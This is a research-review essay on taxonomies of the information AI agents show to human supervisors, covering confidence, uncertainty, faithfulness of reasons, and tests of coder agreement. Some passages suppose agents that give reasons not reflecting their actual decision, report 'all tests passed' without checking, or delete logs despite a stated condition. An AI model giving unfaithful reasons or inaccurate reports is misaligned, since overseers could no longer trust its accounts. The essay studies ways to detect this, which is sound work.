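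Cancro and colleagues most strongly recommend showing uncertainty, especially warnings about unfamiliar input, and sensitivity. They would show both graphically, before or with the recommendation. They argue that agents usually fail in use because the training data didn't match the new case or the developers made a wrong assumption, so the supervisor most needs information that exposes such a mismatch. That would help with the mistyped date of birth. But this argument about why agents fail doesn't establish what helps supervisors. Their table of content types lists 19 papers, of which ten cover influence, three cover uncertainty and only two cover sensitivity.

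The recommendation also shows how easily the categories overlap. Cancro and colleagues suggest graphics for sensitivity that would highlight the features driving a decision, but they define that kind of information as influence.

They also propose that agents should adapt to the supervisor's level of trust. They cite a suggestion by Wintersberger and colleagues to give trust calibration information to distrustful supervisors without burdening those whose trust is already high. This might reduce under-reliance. But supervisors who over-rely on the agent and accept everything it recommends would then see the least information about possible errors.

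Another of their proposals is about rehearsal. Military units build confidence in one another during exercises, and early studies suggest that people and agents also work better together after training. None of the three timings covers rehearsal, and what an agent should disclose during one is still an open question.

### What "confidence" means

Cancro and colleagues show why the field needs a taxonomy by comparing two papers that seem to agree but use "confidence" to mean different things. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence affected people's trust, and McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information can improve trust calibration. According to the survey, the word means historic performance in one paper and how closely the case matches the training data in the other.

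The survey seems to misclassify the message used by Zhang and colleagues, which said that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. They define confidence as the model's predicted probability for the most likely outcome, and they calculated N by multiplying this probability by ten and rounding. They worded it as a frequency because people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They did not count the model's successes on similar people, so the figure belongs under confidence or risk.

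The mistake is understandable, since anyone who saw only the message would take it for a track record. But Cancro and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of presenting values as frequencies, which their taxonomy treats as a matter of modality. The phrase "N times out of 10" should therefore have affected the modality code but not the content code.

The message was also true only in a narrow sense. Zhang and colleagues checked that the model was well calibrated, but the people for whom it gave 80% may have had nothing else in common. One could be a 50-year-old married manager and another a 22-year-old single student.

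The distinction matters most for unusual cases. The earlier formula was 99.6% confident that a man whose recorded age was 85 would not reoffend, although nobody in its data was that old. The same wording would present this confidence as "correct 10 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", even though the formula's actual track record on such individuals would be 0 cases out of 0.

The other half of the comparison is harder to settle because the abstract of McGuirl and Sarter's paper says only that the display shows the system's confidence "in its ability to perform assigned tasks". That could mean the chance that its diagnosis of the icing is right, or how well its training prepared it for the current conditions. To tell which, a coder has to know how the neural network computed the figure.

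"Confidence" can also refer to appetite for risk. In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vorm collected questions that people would ask before following or ignoring a recommendation. The questions grouped under "confidence" included what level of risk the system accepts and what level it thinks the user accepts. An investment program could assign a 95% probability to a fund rising and still be wrong about how much the investor can afford to lose.

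Papers could avoid most of this confusion by reporting what a number measures, how the system computes it and which exact words appear on the screen.

### Three systems coded

The codings below are illustrative and cover the hypothetical parole program, the agent that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles, and the browser-operating agent that priced aquarium tickets. Cancro and colleagues did not code these systems, and no second coder has checked the codings.

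| System | What the supervisor sees | Content | Modality | Interactive | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole program | "80% likely to be right" | Confidence or risk | Values | No | Concurrent |
| Parole program | "Right in 160 of 200 property cases" | Historic performance | Values | No | Concurrent |
| Parole program | A form for changing the number of offences | Sensitivity | Values | Yes | Concurrent |
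| Vehicle planner | Written reasons for Plan A | Logic rationale | Narrative | No | Concurrent |
| Vehicle planner | A chart of factors such as speed | Influence | Graphical | No | Concurrent |
| Vehicle planner | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | Uncertainty | Narrative | No | Concurrent |
| Computer-use agent | A plan the user can edit | Logic rationale | Narrative | Yes | Proactive |
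| Computer-use agent | A log of actions with screenshots | Unclear | Narrative and graphical | No | Unclear |
| Computer-use agent | "Assumed the family lives outside Washington" | Unclear | Narrative | No | Concurrent |

In the table, only the parole program's items include numbers that an examiner could put into the rule for accepting a recommendation. The vehicle operators learned that fog was a problem but had to judge for themselves how much it mattered. The computer-use agent's rows don't show how often it succeeds at similar tasks, which a company might well ask before buying it.

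The coding works worst for the computer-use agent. Its log records what happened, not reasons or estimates. A coder could put the assumption about Washington under uncertainty because the agent didn't know where the family lived, or under logic rationale because the calculation depended on the assumption. The log's timing is also unclear, because entries appear after each action but before the final answer, and the taxonomy's three timings only work if the agent acts or makes its recommendation at a single moment.

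Purpose and expected consequences don't fit the survey's categories neatly either. A coder could class a stated goal as logic rationale, since an example the survey gives of that category is an agent that collects red resources because the user is running low on them. But the category would miss a hotel's commission if developers simply trained the agent on data that favours that hotel, because the commission wouldn't be part of the agent's reasoning. The chance of a bad outcome falls under confidence or risk, but the outcome itself, such as auditors finding that their logs are gone, has no category. Alternatives, such as the vehicle planner's Plan B, have no category either.

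Confidence or risk also combines two quantities that a supervisor must keep separate. In one of the survey's examples, an agent estimates a 57% risk of damage to its equipment. It might still be 99% sure that going ahead is right if the task is to pull someone out of a fire. In the rule for accepting, the 99% is the chance that the recommendation is right, while the risk of damage helps determine how much harm each choice would do.

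These gaps partly result from the survey's date and scope. The 19 papers on content appeared between 1999 and 2021 and mostly concern single predictions or actions. Logs matter much more when an agent takes dozens of steps.

A more basic limit is that a code describes the kind of information but not its quality. In the earlier example, the uniform and discriminating agents' confidence figures would get identical codes, although the discriminating agent's figures help a supervisor find far more errors. The statement "all tests passed" also gets the same code whether the agent wrote it from memory or the software copied it from the test results.

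The taxonomy also leaves out how supervisors use the information. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes the form Virginia judges use when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The cover sheet has a checkbox for recommending an alternative to prison or jail, and the risk score behind the recommendation is in the worksheets. The score would get the same code in the taxonomy if it were printed in large type beside the box. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, so the individual records don't show why the sentences differed. The study also couldn't establish whether adopting the score had widened the gap.

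### Recording whether reasons are faithful and checkable

Other researchers have terms for some of the missing qualities. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation from a *justification*, which argues that a decision is correct but need not reflect how the algorithm reached it. A coder using the 2022 taxonomy could easily classify both as logic rationale.

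A justification isn't necessarily worse than a faithful explanation. Rosenfeld and Richardson give the example of a neural network that rates the similarity of two pictures. Few people could follow its calculation, but anyone can look at the pictures and judge whether the rating makes sense. Anyone classifying these systems should therefore record separately whether the information is faithful to the agent's reasoning and whether a supervisor can check it.

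Lumbroso grades reasons by how far another person can examine them. If an agent proposes to delete some logs because "they are old and the disk is full", the reason is *legible*, meaning someone else can read and assess it. Adding "but I would keep them if an audit were due" makes it *contestable*, because it specifies what would overturn the decision. The reason is *verifiable* if someone can check it against what the agent does.

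Lumbroso proposes a *reconstruction test* to make that check. A reader who had no part in the work sees only the agent's record and predicts whether a change to the task would change the agent's choice. Here, the reader would predict that the agent will keep the logs if the request mentions an audit on Monday. Someone then gives the same model the original and altered requests, without the record, and compares its choices. A change that shouldn't matter, such as a different colour scheme on the website, serves as a control.

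If the agent deletes the logs despite the audit, the condition it stated may not have affected its original choice. The model may also behave inconsistently, or the new run may lack some context that the original had, so a failed prediction is a reason to investigate. A successful prediction shows that the record predicted the agent's choice, but not that the disk was full. Lumbroso reports no results from the test, and the paper's positive examples come from Lumbroso's own projects and are presented as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

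The reconstruction test measures an aspect of faithfulness that no one can judge just by looking at a screen. Determining whether information is discriminating also requires testing it on cases with known answers. A coder could at least record who or what produced each item, since that is usually a matter of fact. For example, a log entry comes from the software, a summary from the model, and an accuracy figure from the developers.

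### Other classifications

*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviews research on programs that can explain their reasoning or justify their behaviour. Many of these programs apply stored rules to problems such as diagnosis. The paper distinguishes four types of explanation. A *trace* gives the steps that led to a conclusion, and a *justification* gives the deeper knowledge that supports those steps. A *strategic* explanation describes the program's overall problem-solving method. A *terminological* explanation defines the terms the program uses.

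Definitions are easy to overlook and have no category in the 2022 taxonomy. If the parole program counts an overturned conviction as a "prior offence", an examiner who reads the definition knows to check for overturned convictions. A chart of influential inputs would show only that prior offences mattered.

Lim and Dey (2009), in *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, started from what users want to know about context-aware applications, which act on circumstances they detect, such as a person's location. Users' questions included why an application did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if the circumstances changed and how certain it was. Sorting information by the question it answers helps a designer find questions that a display doesn't answer.

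Vorm applied a similar approach to recommendations. Graduate students in human-computer interaction read five invented scenarios, including one in which a program recommends cancer treatments and another in which a program predicts which job candidates will do well. They wrote on sticky notes what they would ask before deciding whether to follow each recommendation, then sorted the notes into groups.

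Several of their questions concern things the 2022 taxonomy leaves out. They asked how current the data were, what would happen if they declined, and whether the purpose of the recommendation was to serve them or something else, such as corporate profit.

The students most wanted information about data, logic and confidence, and they gave more weight to uncertainty and confidence when the decision was risky. But Vorm did not measure how much the students agreed, and the students' discussion of how needs depend on the user's role was contentious. The paper's text also describes being able to correct the system as highly desirable, while its table of findings gives the matching category the lowest preference. Even a clear result would not show what information people would use, because the students only said what they wanted.

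Lyons's 2013 proposal for robots covers purpose in its intentional model. It also includes a teamwork model and models of the robot's task, its method of analysis, its surroundings and its human partner's condition, such as fatigue. These categories are useful for comparing teams in which responsibility shifts between human and machine. They are less useful for the parole examiner, whose program never takes over the hearing.

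Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, classify *assurances*, which are any properties or behaviours of an agent that raise or lower a user's trust. Their seven classes range from assurances integral to how the agent works to supplemental ones that don't affect its performance. One of their examples is a vehicle that estimates its risk of a collision and slows down when the risk is high. Slowing down is part of how the vehicle drives, and a passenger can notice it without reading a message. An explanation added to the screen afterwards would be supplemental.

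The scale is most useful to engineers, who must build in integral assurances from the start but can add supplemental ones later. Israelsen and Ahmed expect supplemental assurances to influence people less dependably. That is plausible but needs testing, since integral assurances can also confuse people, as when a vehicle slows down for no visible reason.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) classifies how agents communicate what they intend to do. It combines three levels of transparency with three levels of task. *Operational* tasks are immediate actions, such as the aquarium agent opening the price page. *Tactical* tasks are short sequences, such as finding the prices and multiplying by four. *Strategic* tasks are broader goals, such as finding out whether the family would save money. A third dimension is the sense through which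 a person receives the message, such as sight, hearing or touch.

The task levels refer to how far ahead an intention reaches, although Li and colleagues describe them as "when" an agent communicates. An agent can state a strategic goal before, during or after its work, so the levels differ from timing in the 2022 taxonomy.

Li and colleagues' transparency levels don't quite match those of the earlier army model, although both build on Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The army model puts an agent's goals and proposed action at level 1, while Li and colleagues put goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3. One "level 3" display could therefore forecast consequences while another only announces the agent's next move.

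| Classification | What it classifies | Comparison it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancro and colleagues | Information attached to one recommendation | Displays that help one supervisor accept or reject single outputs |
| Gregor and Benbasat | Types of explanation | Programs that reason from explicit rules and defined terms |
| Lim and Dey | Questions users ask | Whether two displays answer the same questions |
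| Lyons | What a robot and a person should know about each other | Teams that share or exchange tasks |
| Israelsen and Ahmed | Properties and behaviours that affect trust | Designs that build assurance in or add it later |
| Li and colleagues | Messages about what an agent intends | Robots, vehicles and assistants that act near or with people |

### Testing a taxonomy

A taxonomy is of little use for comparison if two people using it assign different codes to the same display. Cancro and colleagues do not report testing whether coders agree, and the dispute over "confidence" suggests that such a test is needed.

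The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 messages into confidence and historic performance. Each puts 80 under confidence and 20 under historic performance, and they agree on 70 messages. If they had assigned the categories at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the messages on average. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore only 0.06.

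Coders can also agree and be wrong. If both judged the income-prediction message by its wording, they would code it as historic performance and kappa would be 1. The instructions have to specify whether to code from the message on the screen or from the method that produced the number, and the coders need access to that method.

The categories should also predict what supervisors do. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, separated the possible effects of explanations on whether people use them, what people learn, how they perceive the system, and what they decide. A category could predict one of these effects and not the others. In the beer-review experiment, hand-picked highlighting made people rate the AI's help as more useful without significantly improving their accuracy. Israelsen and Ahmed cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues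 in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise reported trust, but people's behaviour didn't change to match.

A taxonomy of these systems should predict how well supervisors tell right recommendations from wrong ones and how readily they accept recommendations. To test one, researchers could use it to classify the displays in published experiments without looking at the results, then check whether the classifications predict both outcomes in experiments they had set aside. The classifications would have to predict better than simpler measures, such as the accuracy of the agent and of people working alone.

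Existing results give some reason to doubt that such categories predict performance. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues sorted displays by whether they included an explanation, and including one made almost no difference to how well people performed with an AI. In the experiment with falling dots, four AIs with the same accuracy would all get the same code for their confidence figures, yet people did much better with the AIs whose figures were more discriminating. The code can't predict much unless coders also record how discriminating the figures are.

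New experiments could test the categories more directly. Testing all 126 codes in one experiment, with 30 people for each, would require 3,780 participants, so it makes more sense to vary one dimension at a time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for research on whether people's trust is better calibrated when they see measured estimates of an agent's reliability or the agent's own statements of confidence. In the 2022 taxonomy, this is roughly a comparison of historic performance with confidence. The match is inexact because some of the estimates measure how consistently an agent behaves, and an agent can be consistently wrong.

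Such an experiment should vary the wording separately from the source of the number. Some people would see the agent's own estimate as "80% likely to be right" and others as "right in 8 of 10 similar cases", and the measured estimate would appear in the same two forms. Coders would need to record what the screen says if decisions depended mainly on the wording, or how the system computed the number if decisions depended mainly on its source.
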